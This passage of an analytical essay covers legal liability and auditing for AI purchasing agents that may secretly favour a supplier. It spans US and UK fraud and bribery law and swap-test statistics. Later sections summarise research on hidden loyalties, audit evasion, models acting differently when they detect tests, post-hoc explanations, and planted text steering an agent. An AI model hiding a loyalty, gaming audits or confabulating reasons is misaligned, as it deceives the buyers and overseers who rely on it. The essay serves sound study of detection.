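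At the hearing, according to Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested an alternative to the tool analogy, in which the user might be giving Perplexity a key that Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. Perplexity preferred to compare the Assistant to a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*. Amazon replied that Perplexity itself had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. The judges decided only that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not amount to entering Amazon's servers, without choosing between these comparisons.

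The judges in the Amazon case also had to address *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit held a company liable after its service caused messages to be sent on Facebook. The court there had mostly considered whether Facebook authorised the access, and had assumed that the company was the one accessing the site. The judges in the Amazon case relied partly on lenity, the rule that courts should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's interpretation, customers might have committed a crime just by using the Assistant.

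Amazon also argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product for its user. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* reports that the judges found this evidence of harm comparatively weak and abstract. They were deciding whether Amazon needed an injunction, so a shopper who had overpaid because of a hidden commission would be in a different position.

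#### What the ruling left open

The judges limited their decision to access under the two hacking statutes, on the facts before them. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs, for what the Assistant does. Cooley adds that an AI company might itself "access" a website if it exercised more control over its agent, or if its own servers contacted the site. Amazon can still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. In a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that this could expose users to claims. He also expects expensive disputes over how much help a software company can give before courts treat it as the one acting.

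Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something its own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes Amazon's shift from hacking law to contract law. Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, Meta's AI assistant, with a notice that unauthorised agents violate the conditions its customers have accepted.

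At a hearing on 20 November, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim would fit the August ruling, since an employee is a person and can access a website. By 1 December the judge had narrowed the amended suit but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). The August ruling remains a judgement about the likely success of Amazon's case, based on an early record.

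The manufacturer would gain little from either side's position, because it invited the purchasing agent into its own systems, whereas Amazon objected to an agent that entered its store. Treating the user as the one who accesses a computer may also obscure who did wrong. Suppose hidden text from X leads the agent into a restricted part of a rival's website. By analogy with the Assistant, the manufacturer would have accessed the site, though it didn't intend to go there. X intended the intrusion but never contacted the rival's computer. A court could avoid this result by finding that X caused the access through someone else's tool, but the Ninth Circuit had no reason to consider such a case.

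### Secretly using the principal's information

A person can commit fraud with information they were entitled to have. James O'Hagan was a partner in a Minneapolis law firm that was advising Grand Metropolitan, a British company planning a bid for Pillsbury. He did no work on the bid, but he bought Pillsbury shares and options before the announcement and made more than $4.3 million. O'Hagan owed no duty to Pillsbury or to the people who sold to him. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court held that he could still be guilty of securities fraud because he had deceived his firm and its client.

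Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg reasoned that a person who pretends to be loyal while secretly trading on a principal's information defrauds the principal of the exclusive use of that information. The fraud was complete when O'Hagan traded, not when he learned about the bid. In *Van Buren*, by contrast, the officer's right to obtain the information defeated the charge. If O'Hagan had told both his firm and Grand Metropolitan that he planned to trade, he would not have deceived them or committed this offence, although he might still have broken a duty of loyalty under state law.

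O'Hagan's crime involved securities, but American prosecutors can use the federal wire fraud statute against the misuse of other business information. The statute covers schemes to obtain money or property by deception through interstate electronic communications. In *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), a *Wall Street Journal* columnist told stockbrokers what he was about to publish, and the Supreme Court treated the newspaper's confidential plans as its property. If someone at the deployer secretly passed the rival's $9,400 quote to X so that X could bid $9,390, a prosecutor could similarly argue that the manufacturer's confidential information was its property.

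In the main example, somebody withholds information from the manufacturer (that X pays a commission), but nobody takes information from it. Withholding alone isn't enough for wire fraud, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023) that depriving people of information they need for a business decision doesn't amount to taking their property.

A prosecutor would have a better case if the deployer had lied to win the manufacturer's business. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), a contractor won public painting work by falsely claiming that it would buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. It did the painting and argued that it never meant to cause a financial loss. The Supreme Court upheld the fraud convictions because the contractor had used a material lie to get the money. By the same reasoning, a deployer that sold its agent as impartial while knowing that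 commissions influenced it could be guilty of obtaining the subscription fees by fraud, even if the agent was otherwise worth the price.

### Kickbacks and honest services

American federal law has a more specific offence for bribed agents. Since 1988 its definition of fraud has included schemes to deprive someone of "the intangible right of honest services". Read literally, this could make almost any disloyalty at work a federal crime, but in *Skilling v. United States* (2010) the Supreme Court confined it to bribes and kickbacks. Prosecutors had accused Jeffrey Skilling, who had run the energy company Enron, of misleading its shareholders about its finances. They didn't allege that he had taken a bribe or kickback from anyone outside the company, so his conduct was not honest-services fraud.

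Ginsburg explained that kickbacks need separate treatment because, unlike in an ordinary fraud, the offender's gain need not be the victim's loss. When a mayor takes a bribe to award a contract, the money comes from a contractor who hasn't been deceived, and the city may pay no more than it would have otherwise. The manufacturer's purchasing manager would be in the mayor's position if he took $192 to add a rule favouring X, even if the order had saved the manufacturer money.

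Prosecutors also charged Van Buren with this offence for the same search. Unlike the access charge, it depended on his reason for searching. The jury convicted him, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because the judge had wrongly instructed the jury about bribery of officials.

The deployer is harder to prosecute than the manager. Courts have usually required a relationship of trust between the person who takes the kickback and the victim, so a prosecutor would face the same dispute over the deployer's duty of loyalty as the manufacturer would in a civil case. A deployer with a contractual duty to put its customers first would be easier to prosecute than one that openly acted as a reseller.

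In *Skilling*, the Supreme Court also refused the government's request to keep undisclosed self-dealing within honest-services fraud. If the deployer secretly owned X and told the agent to favour it, the deployer would profit from the $9,600 sale without taking a payment from an outsider. The manufacturer would still have overpaid by $200, but this would not be honest-services fraud. A large platform can profit from steering customers towards its own products without any outside payment, so the offence may not cover one of the more likely forms of disloyalty.

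### Abuse of position in English law

Section 4 of the UK's Fraud Act 2006 covers self-dealing more easily. A person commits fraud by abuse of position if they:

- occupy a position that carries an expectation that they will safeguard another person's financial interests, or not act against them;
- dishonestly abuse that position;
- intend the abuse to make a gain for themselves or someone else, or to cause another person a loss or expose them to the risk of one.

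The third part closely matches the idea of an undisclosed beneficiary, because the gain can go to anyone. The purchasing manager could be guilty whether X paid him, paid his brother, or paid nobody and simply won the sale. A prosecutor does not have to identify a bribe or prove that the manufacturer lost money. An omission is enough, so a manager who discovered someone else's rule favouring X and dishonestly left it in place to benefit a friend might also be guilty.

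The first part imposes a limit similar to that in the car finance cases. In *R v Valujevs* (2014), which concerned gangmasters accused of exploiting migrant workers, the Court of Appeal held that the test is what a reasonable person would expect, and that the defendant's position must resemble a fiduciary's. Ordinary traders may pursue their own interests. The purchasing manager clearly meets this condition, and so would a deployer that had promised to put the manufacturer's interests first. A deployer that only sold software would have a stronger defence.

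English courts decide whether conduct was dishonest using the two-step test from the UK Supreme Court's decision in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). They first establish what the defendant actually knew or believed about the facts, then ask whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest in those circumstances. A deployer could therefore be dishonest even if it thought hidden commissions were acceptable because its competitors took them, but might not be if it honestly believed the manufacturer had received a clear disclosure.

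The Fraud Act also covers outsiders who mislead software. Someone who dishonestly makes a false statement to gain money can commit fraud under section 2, even if the statement is made to a system designed to respond to communications, with or without a human involved. A hidden line claiming that the rival had sold out could therefore count even if no person read it. A line that merely told the agent to prefer X would be harder to prosecute under section 2, because an instruction isn't true or false.

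### Bribing a private buyer

X could also be guilty of bribery. Under the UK's Bribery Act 2010, a person commits an offence by offering or giving an advantage intending someone to perform a business function improperly. "Improperly" includes breaking a reasonable expectation of good faith or impartiality. The person who receives the money need not be the one who acts improperly, so X could still be liable after paying the manager's brother instead. A deployer's staff might owe the same impartiality if customers could reasonably expect it of them.

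No general US federal law makes it a crime to bribe a private company's buyer, but many state laws do. New York makes it a crime to give an agent or employee a benefit without the principal's consent and with intent to influence their conduct in the principal's affairs. The prosecutor need not prove that the bribe worked. The $192 would make this a misdemeanour, because the felony requires a benefit of more than $1,000 and a loss to the principal of more than $250.

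California's commercial bribery statute would not cover the $192, because it excludes benefits of $250 or less. It also requires intent to injure or defraud an employer or a competitor. Federal prosecutors can sometimes rely on state commercial bribery laws through the Travel Act, which punishes people who use interstate travel or communications to promote certain crimes. In *Perrin v. United States* (1979), the Supreme Court held that these crimes include commercial bribery under state law.

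All these laws assume that the person taking the bribe, or the person it is meant to influence, is a human or a company. X can bribe the purchasing manager or the deployer, but not the AI purchasing agent. If X won the order by planting text that only the agent read, it corrupted the decision without paying anyone, so a prosecutor would have to look to fraud law instead.

### Whose state of mind counts?

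According to Stockopedia, Judge John Hinderaker asked at the Amazon hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The Ninth Circuit could avoid the question because it treated the user as the person accessing Amazon. A court hearing a fraud case over the purchasing agent could often avoid it too, since someone usually arranged the favouritism.

A person can commit a crime through someone who doesn't know what they are doing. English courts have long treated a defendant who uses a child or an unwitting messenger as the offender, and American federal law punishes anyone who wilfully causes an act that would be a crime if they had done it themselves. The same reasoning should apply to software. If the purchasing manager takes $192 and writes the rule that favours X, he acts dishonestly and causes the order. It doesn't matter that the agent knew nothing about the money, just as it wouldn't matter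 if the manager had deceived a junior colleague into placing the order.

The person who paid may not be the person who steered the agent, and each one's guilt depends on what that person knew. An X salesman who pays the deployer "for marketing" may honestly believe that the deployer's customers know about the arrangement. An engineer who adds a rule preferring "strategic suppliers" may not know that X is paying for it. Neither would be guilty of fraud on those facts, but a sales director who knew about the payment and knew it was being kept from customers could be.

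Fraud is harder to prove when a company's knowledge is divided between departments. Suppose the deployer's testers know that the agent favours whichever supplier is listed first, while its sales staff sell the first position without knowing about the bias. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an American appeals court allowed the jury to add together what different employees knew about large cash withdrawals that the bank had failed to report. Courts have generally been more reluctant to infer an intention to defraud from employees' combined knowledge, because dishonesty requires somebody to recognise the deception.

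Since September 2025, a large organisation in the UK can also be guilty of failing to prevent fraud if an employee or other associated person commits fraud to benefit it. The organisation has a defence if it had reasonable procedures to prevent the fraud. A prosecutor needn't show that the directors knew anything, but some person must still have committed the underlying fraud.

#### The programmer in Quoine v B2C2

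A Singapore cryptocurrency case shows what courts may do when software trades with nobody watching. Quoine ran an exchange on which its own program placed many of the orders. On 19 April 2017 a fault disrupted that program, and the market ran short of offers. A trading program belonging to another company, B2C2, then sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, some 250 times the going rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the buyers had traded by mistake, which could undo the contracts if B2C2 had known about it.

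In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), B2C2's program made trades that nobody at the company knew about when they happened. A majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal therefore looked at the knowledge of Maxime Boonen, the director who had written most of the program. The program was deterministic, so it always produced the same output from the same input. The judges considered what Boonen knew from the time he wrote it until the trades took place. He had set 10 bitcoin as a fallback price for times when the market had too few orders, but had not expected anyone to trade at that price by mistake. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract.

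Jonathan Mance, dissenting, thought this approach was wrong for a program that trades without human involvement. In his view, the court should have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning about the trades. He concluded that such a trader would have recognised a fundamental mistake at once.

*Quoine* was a contract case, so it doesn't settle what a criminal court would do. Its reasoning fits the purchasing manager who writes a fixed rule favouring X, because the rule carries out his plan, but it fits a language model less well, because no one person wrote the decision to buy from X. The period the judges chose is still useful, because if knowledge counts until the moment of the trade, a deployer that discovered a bias after releasing its agent couldn't rely on having been unaware of it when it built the software.

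#### Judging the conduct by an objective standard

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that a company should not escape liability because its software lacks intentions. They point out that the law often judges people without examining their thoughts. Courts may presume that people intend the reasonably foreseeable consequences of their actions, or require reasonable care whatever they intended. Ayres and Balkin would apply such objective standards to AI programs. Responsibility would fall on the people and companies that design, deploy and use the software, since they are the ones who can reduce its risks.

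For the order to X, a court could ask whether a reasonable buyer with both quotes would have paid $200 more for an equal part. A reasonable buyer wouldn't have, so the manufacturer could claim compensation without establishing why the model chose X. Mance's approach in *Quoine* similarly spares the court from having to find a programmer whose thoughts explain the result. Companies would also gain nothing by replacing a human buyer, whose motives a court can examine, with software that has none.

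But an objective standard measures the quality of a decision and reveals little about whom it served. An agent that misread the rival's quote and an agent with secret instructions to favour X would both fail the reasonable buyer test. An agent that secretly favoured X when the two prices were equal would pass it. The standard therefore works better for compensating losses than for identifying disloyalty. It would be a poor basis for a fraud conviction, which is supposed to distinguish cheating from making a bad purchase.

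### When nobody intended the favouritism

Suppose X won the order only because it came first in the list, and nobody at the developer, the deployer or X knows about the model's bias. The agent was allowed to use the ordering system, so *Van Buren* rules out an access offence. X didn't bribe anyone, and nobody was dishonest. Even the consultant who collects 2% of X's sales did nothing to cause this sale. None of the fraud or bribery offences described above would apply, even if the agent repeated the choice a thousand times and cost the manufacturer $200,000.

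The result could change once someone suspects the bias. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court drew on criminal law to explain when deliberate ignorance counts as knowledge. The defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A deployer might meet both conditions if its engineers warned that the agent probably favoured first-listed suppliers and its managers cancelled the test that would have confirmed it. Failing to think of running the test would not be enough.

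Even then, a prosecutor would have to prove more than knowledge of the bias. A deployer that knows its agent has a flaw and keeps quiet may only be selling a bad product. It comes closer to fraud if it advertises the agent as impartial or sells X the first position in the list. The contracts and advertisements would show what the deployer sold and promised, but the prosecutor would usually have to prove what it knew from circumstantial evidence, such as the dates of its tests and staff messages about them.

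## Can an agent's purpose be inferred from what it does?

The manufacturer usually can't read the deployer's files, but it can see what the agent buys. It can infer very little from a single order to X, because the $9,600 order would look the same whatever the agent's reason. The agent may have had good reason to think X's part was more reliable, it may have gone back to X because it bought there last time, it may have misread the rival's quote, or it may favour X.

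An honest error is more likely than it may seem. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which shopping agents chose among products that were identical except that one was cheaper. When the difference was 1%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose a more expensive product more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o more than 25%. Newer models did better, but GPT-4.1 still missed small discounts in about 9% of trials. The researchers hadn't told the models to look for the lowest price, and today's models probably make fewer mistakes. But the rival's quote is only about 2% below X's, so the manufacturer would need to know how often its own agent makes such mistakes before treating the $200 as suspicious.

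### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone isn't enough to determine this. The paper is about humans, but the proof doesn't depend on the agent being human.

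An agent can be modelled as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R scores every possible action by how much the agent wants it. The planner p, which includes all the agent's mistakes and habits, turns those scores into a policy π, which specifies what the agent does in each situation. An observer sees only π, and a reward function and planner together explain it if p(R) = π.

The proof takes one line. Choose any reward function at all, and there is a planner that ignores it and produces π anyway, so every goal is compatible with every policy. That planner is a cheat, but less artificial pairs also fit the order to X:

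| What the agent aims at | How it chooses | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The best terms for the manufacturer | Compares offers well and has evidence that X's part is better | Quality |
| The best terms for the manufacturer | Misreads the rival's quote | Error |
| Nothing in particular | Repeats the previous order | Habit |
| More sales for X | Compares offers well | Favouritism |
| Fewer sales for X | Always picks the option that serves its aim worst | Absurd, but it fits |

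Watching an agent for longer doesn't solve the problem of inferring its purpose. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, and many pairings of a goal with a way of choosing actions still fit that behavior.

The last row is hardly more complicated than the row above it, although most people would reject it as needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Putting a minus sign in front of both parts of any sensible pair (p, R) adds almost nothing to that program. The new agent wants the opposite and pursues its goals backwards, so it behaves identically. Some of the simplest explanations are useless, such as the one in which the agent wants nothing and just follows π. The argument relies on a reasonable choice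 of programming language, and the claim that sensible explanations are more complex than the useless ones is a conjecture.

People nevertheless routinely infer each other's goals and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and the mistakes they tend to make. They call these normative assumptions, which can't be derived from observation.

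An investigator could assume, for example, that the purchasing agent misreads quotes equally often whoever sent them. Error and favouritism would then have different effects, because misreading should lose supplier X and its rival the same number of orders. The investigator can also ask only whether the supplier's identity changes the agent's choice, rather than what the agent wants. An experiment can answer that question because it is about the agent's policy.

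### How to run a swap test

Investigators of hiring discrimination have long had to infer employers' reasons from their decisions. A single rejection proves little, because the employer may have had a good reason for it. Investigators therefore send out pairs of applications that match in everything relevant to the job and differ only in a detail such as a name that suggests the applicant's race. If employers reply more often to one group of names across many pairs, the names affected their decisions.

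A swap test does this to an AI agent. It changes only who would benefit from a decision and checks whether the decision changes. Software is easier to test than an employer, since it can face thousands of similar decisions without remembering the earlier ones. For the purchasing agent, the test could go like this:

1. Write two offers that are equal in everything the manufacturer cares about, such as price, delivery date, quality record and warranty.
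2. Toss a coin to decide which offer carries X's name and which carries the rival's. Toss another to decide which one the agent sees first.
3. Run the agent with its normal instructions and tools but a fresh memory, and record which supplier wins.
4. Repeat with many different parts and quantities, and count X's wins.
5. Run the whole test again with a control supplier in X's place. It should be about as well known as X, and nobody should suspect it of paying anyone.
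6. Change one other thing at a time. Raise X's price to $9,600 against $9,400, for instance, then give the rival the higher price instead.

The coin tosses matter because the order of a list can affect what an agent chooses. Allouah and colleagues arranged eight products in two rows and found that all three of their main models preferred the top row. They estimated that moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied its odds of being chosen over any given competitor by about 3.4 for Claude Sonnet 4. If X always came first in the test, the auditor might measure a preference for first place and attribute it to X. Telling the agent to ignore position made little difference, so the auditor has to randomise the order.

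Step 6 separates carelessness from favouritism. If the agent buys the more expensive part 10% of the time whichever supplier offers it, it is careless, and the manufacturer should complain about the quality of its work. If it buys the more expensive part 40% of the time when X offers it but 2% when the rival does, it is willing to pay extra to buy from X.

The auditor's software needs checking too. Maier and colleagues, who repeated the sponsored-flight experiments described earlier, found three silent errors in their test program, each of which had shifted a reported rate by tens of percentage points. An auditor who plans to accuse someone should keep the code and every raw answer.

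### How many trials does it take?

Suppose X wins 232 of 400 equal pairs, or 58%. If its name made no difference, it would win about half. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. X's win rate is 8 points above half, which is 3.2 standard errors (a z-score of 3.2). Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 700 tests.

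This assumes that the trials are independent. If the auditor uses only 20 different parts and repeats each one 20 times, the agent may give nearly the same answer every time, and the 400 trials could provide little more evidence than 20 would.

Smaller preferences take far more work. An auditor normally accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real preference, which statisticians call 80% power. If X's true win rate is q, the number of pairs needed is about

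n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(q(1 − q))) / (q − 0.5)]².

| The agent's preference for X | X's overall win rate | Equal pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate, in every case | 58% | 300 |
| Slight, in every case | 52% | 4,900 |
| Total, but in only 10% of cases | 55% | 780 |
| Total, but in only 1% of cases | 50.5% | 78,500 |
| Total, but in only one case in 10,000 | 50.005% | 785 million |

At five cents a trial, 4,900 pairs would cost $245, and 78,500 would cost about $3,900, roughly what the manufacturer overpays on 20 orders like the one to X. The auditor can't practically detect the case in the last row, because a condition that occurs once in 10,000 cases has only a 4% chance of appearing in 400 trials. The auditor would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and even then couldn't tell that single win for X from any other.

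If the auditor suspects that the agent favours X only when buying one particular valve, however, it can test only that valve. If the agent then chose X ten times out of ten, that would be strong evidence, because a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row only about once in a thousand attempts.

An auditor who doesn't know which supplier to suspect and tests all 20 should expect one false alarm at the 5% level even if the agent is impartial. The usual correction is a stricter threshold, 5% divided by the number of suppliers. X's z-score of 3.2 would be significant among 20 suppliers but would narrowly miss the threshold among 40.

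Including a control supplier also increases the number of trials needed. Suppose the control wins 212 of its 400 trials, or 53%. X did 5 points better, but the standard error of the difference is about 3.5 points, giving a z-score of only 1.4. The auditor can therefore say that the agent favours X over the rival, but not that it treats X differently from other well-known suppliers. To establish a 5-point difference with 80% power, the auditor would need about 1,550 trials each for X and the control.

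A statistically significant preference may also be too small to matter. Discrimination law has rules of thumb for judging size. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) mentions the American four-fifths rule, under which each protected group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most successful group's. It also mentions a New York City law that makes auditors of certain hiring tools report similar ratios. The four-fifths rule doesn't protect suppliers, but it gives a sense of scale. If X wins 58% of the time and its rival 42%, the ratio is 0.72 and the agent fails, while at 52% to 48% the ratio is 0.92 and it passes.

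### What a positive result shows

If X wins 232 of 400 equal pairs (58%), its name influences the agent, but the result doesn't show that the name decided any particular order. X would have won about 200 of the pairs anyway. If the name only ever helps X, it accounts for about 32 of the 232 wins, so each win has about a 14% chance of being due to the name. A manufacturer could be confident that the agent is biased without knowing which orders it lost money on.

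A result that favours one company does not show that anyone paid for it or intended it, because agents favour some names without being told to. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on real search results for products, hotels and academic papers. It compared items that met the same requirements but came from different websites, and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. For the four most common websites in each field, it found a statistically significant preference for or against the site in 110 of 144 combinations of model and website. All 12 models favoured Walmart, while only two favoured Target. Ten favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

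These preferences could outweigh a difference in quality. Song and colleagues paired items so that one met one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases in which the agent chose exactly one of the two. When the worse item came from a favoured site and the better one from a site the model avoided, the agent typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. With the sites reversed, it did so 2% of the time. In a swap test, the researchers then put different sites' names on the same item. For every model in every field, the item did better under a favoured site's name than under an avoided one's, so the name itself had an effect.

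Song and colleagues found two ways such a preference can arise without a bribe. During training, a model can learn to treat a website as a sign of quality because it often has the better item. The model may also fill gaps in a listing with what it already associates with the site, and supplying the missing details reduced the preference. For the manufacturer, this suggests giving the agent complete quotes before accusing anyone. If a preference for X disappears once the quote includes the rival's delivery record, missing information probably caused it.

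Fame has a similar effect. Chu and Hou estimate from the brand experiments described earlier that an unknown brand had to be priced about 7.3% below a famous one to win half of their direct comparisons. A well-known X might therefore keep an order despite charging 2% more than an obscure rival, even without any arrangement to favor it.

A preference can also be consistent without being corrupt. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) asked three AI assistants 207 questions. In at least half of the topics, each assistant had a favourite that appeared among its top five recommendations more than 80% of the time, however the user phrased the question. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models favour the company they identify as their developer, and that giving a model a different identity changes which company it favours. If the developer of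 the purchasing agent's model also owned X, a swap test might reveal an unplanned preference for X.

An auditor can narrow down the causes without seeing inside the model. If the preference disappears when the same model runs without the deployer's instructions, those instructions probably caused it. If it remains, and the control supplier gets no such advantage, the model itself is the suspected cause. Neither result shows whether anyone paid for the preference, so establishing that requires evidence of the payment itself.

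### What a negative result can miss

Even if X wins 200 of 400 pairs, the agent could still be following the rule of the corrupt purchasing manager described earlier, because that rule rewards ten years of on-time deliveries and never mentions X. A careful auditor gives both offers the same delivery record, so the rule doesn't affect the choice between them. To catch it, the auditor would have to vary the delivery record and notice that the agent gives it far more weight than the manufacturer would.

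The test also has to include the whole agent. If the auditor gives the model two quotes directly, the test won't detect a search tool that hides the rival's quote. If the auditor writes the offers, the test would miss any hidden instruction on X's real website.

Averages can hide preferences that cancel out. In one experiment, *Structured but Fragile* (2026) had AI models score plans for defending computer networks, and switched the labels naming the model that wrote each plan. Seeing its own name on a plan changed a model's score by 0.0 on average. That is some evidence against self-preference, but the average could also be 0.0 if one model favoured itself and another marked itself down. Similarly, a purchasing agent that favours X for valves and avoids it for pumps might choose X 50% of the time overall, so the auditor should check each type of part separately.

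Some bad deals result from poor bargaining rather than the supplier's identity. In simulated bargaining between buyers and sellers, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that the buyer's share of the gains depended heavily on which company's model was negotiating. It ranged from 52.7% to 91.4% with Alibaba's Qwen models and from 44.3% to 53.9% with Google's Gemini models. An agent that bargains badly overpays every supplier alike, so a swap test would correctly find no favouritism even though the manufacturer was losing money.

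### How often do audits find something hidden?

A swap test starts from a suspicion, which makes it much easier than an audit that starts with only the model and looks for any hidden behaviour. Lamerton and Roger (2026) found in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that audits limited to inputs and outputs mostly missed a narrow secret loyalty, and did somewhat better once the auditor knew who the beneficiary was.

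Broader behaviours are easier to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% by having a helper model write many varied openings for the target to continue. On the group of models hardest to audit, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Overall, tools that inspect a model's internals did worse than the best tools that used only its inputs and outputs.

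One of the 14 behaviours resembles favouring a supplier. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary questioning rarely exposed this, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work at Anthropic. One tool made the model write the user's side of the conversation, and it produced users who said they were from Anthropic. This gave the investigator a company to test, and it then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

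Earlier results from human auditors were also mixed. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two studies from 2025. In one, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. In the other, auditors who could see only inputs and outputs couldn't reliably identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

These rates don't transfer directly to a purchasing agent. An investigator with ten guesses and no leads faces a harder task than a manufacturer that already suspects X. But every model in *AuditBench* had something to find, so the success rates don't show how often the investigator would falsely accuse a model, which matters a good deal to a supplier facing an accusation.

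### When the agent can tell that it is being tested

A negative result is weaker evidence if the agent behaves differently during tests. A buyer bribed by a supplier would choose fairly while an auditor watched, and a model that recognises a test could do the same. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) warns that such recognition could mean a model's behaviour in a test no longer predicts its behaviour in use.

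*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) makes this point formally. Suppose one agent always treats suppliers fairly and another does so only when it detects a test. If the second agent can recognise every test and adjust its behaviour, both produce the same results, and no finite number of tests can distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is similar, but their rival explanations predict the same behaviour everywhere. These two agents behave differently on real orders, so the manufacturer could tell them apart if it could observe them without their detecting the test.

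Models recognise some tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites measurements by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. When the institute asked after an interaction whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. Yet the rate at which they raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An auditor therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of a test just because it never mentions one.

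*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether models act differently when they notice they are being tested. One study it reviews found that open-weight models gave much the same answers whether or not they had remarked on being tested. Another found that such remarks made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more harmful requests. Neither study examined whether models favour a supplier.

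Whether a model recognizes a test seems to depend on the test's style. Donnelly and colleagues trained an open-weight model to print a particular symbol whenever it took a prompt for a test. With no special instructions, the symbol appeared on 90.8% of the questions in a multiple-choice exam and in 7.7% of conversations taken from real users. It never appeared in one set of simulated office tasks, although the original model had remarked in 13.5% of those tasks that it was being evaluated, so the symbol probably misses some cases. Buying a part is an everyday job that shouldn't by itself make a model suspect a test, but four hundred requests for quotes from suppliers whose prices always match to the cent might.

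The deployer could also cheat without the model's help, by writing a program that drops the instruction to favour X whenever the incoming orders look like an audit. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software switched on full emissions controls only when it detected a laboratory test.

The manufacturer can make this harder by building the test from its own recent orders. It would copy real requests, switch the names on the quotes and mix the copies into the agent's normal work from its usual account. Real quotes are rarely equal, so the auditor would run each order both ways and count how often the choice follows the name instead of the offer. The manufacturer would have to cancel the copies before they reached a supplier. It should also repeat the test whenever the model changes, because a clean result may not hold after an update. Allouah and colleagues saw one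 update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash reverse the model's preference from the bottom row of a page to the top.

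## Can the purpose be read from the agent's reasoning or internals?

A swap test can show that X's name changes what the agent buys, but not why. An investigator could look for the reason in the agent's answer when asked about the order, in its chain of thought (the text it wrote while deciding), or in the numbers the model computes internally.

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) ranks such evidence by its distance from the computation. Internal measurements are closest, followed by the raw reasoning text, a provider's summary of that text, and the explanation shown to the user. Each step away can lose something an investigator needs, such as a moment of hesitation, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

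### Asking the agent why it chose X

The manufacturer's purchasing staff can ask the agent why it chose X. Suppose it replies that X has a better delivery record. The agent writes that reply after the order, using the text in its context, which now includes the order itself.

In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open-weight models ten options, told them to choose one secretly, and had them reply only "DONE". Every run contained the same text up to that point, so all runs were in the same internal state and none could hold a choice of its own. When he later asked which option they had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten. Once a model had named an option, it kept to it about 99% of the time, and its explanations justified that option. But when Shkolnikov wrote a choice and a reason into the conversation beforehand, the models reported that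 reason.

The agent's answer is therefore most useful when the cause of its choice is still in the text it can read. For example, it can repeat a deployer's instruction to prefer partner suppliers. If the preference came from training, the agent may have no instruction to repeat, and it may have come up with the supplier's delivery record as a reason after placing the order.
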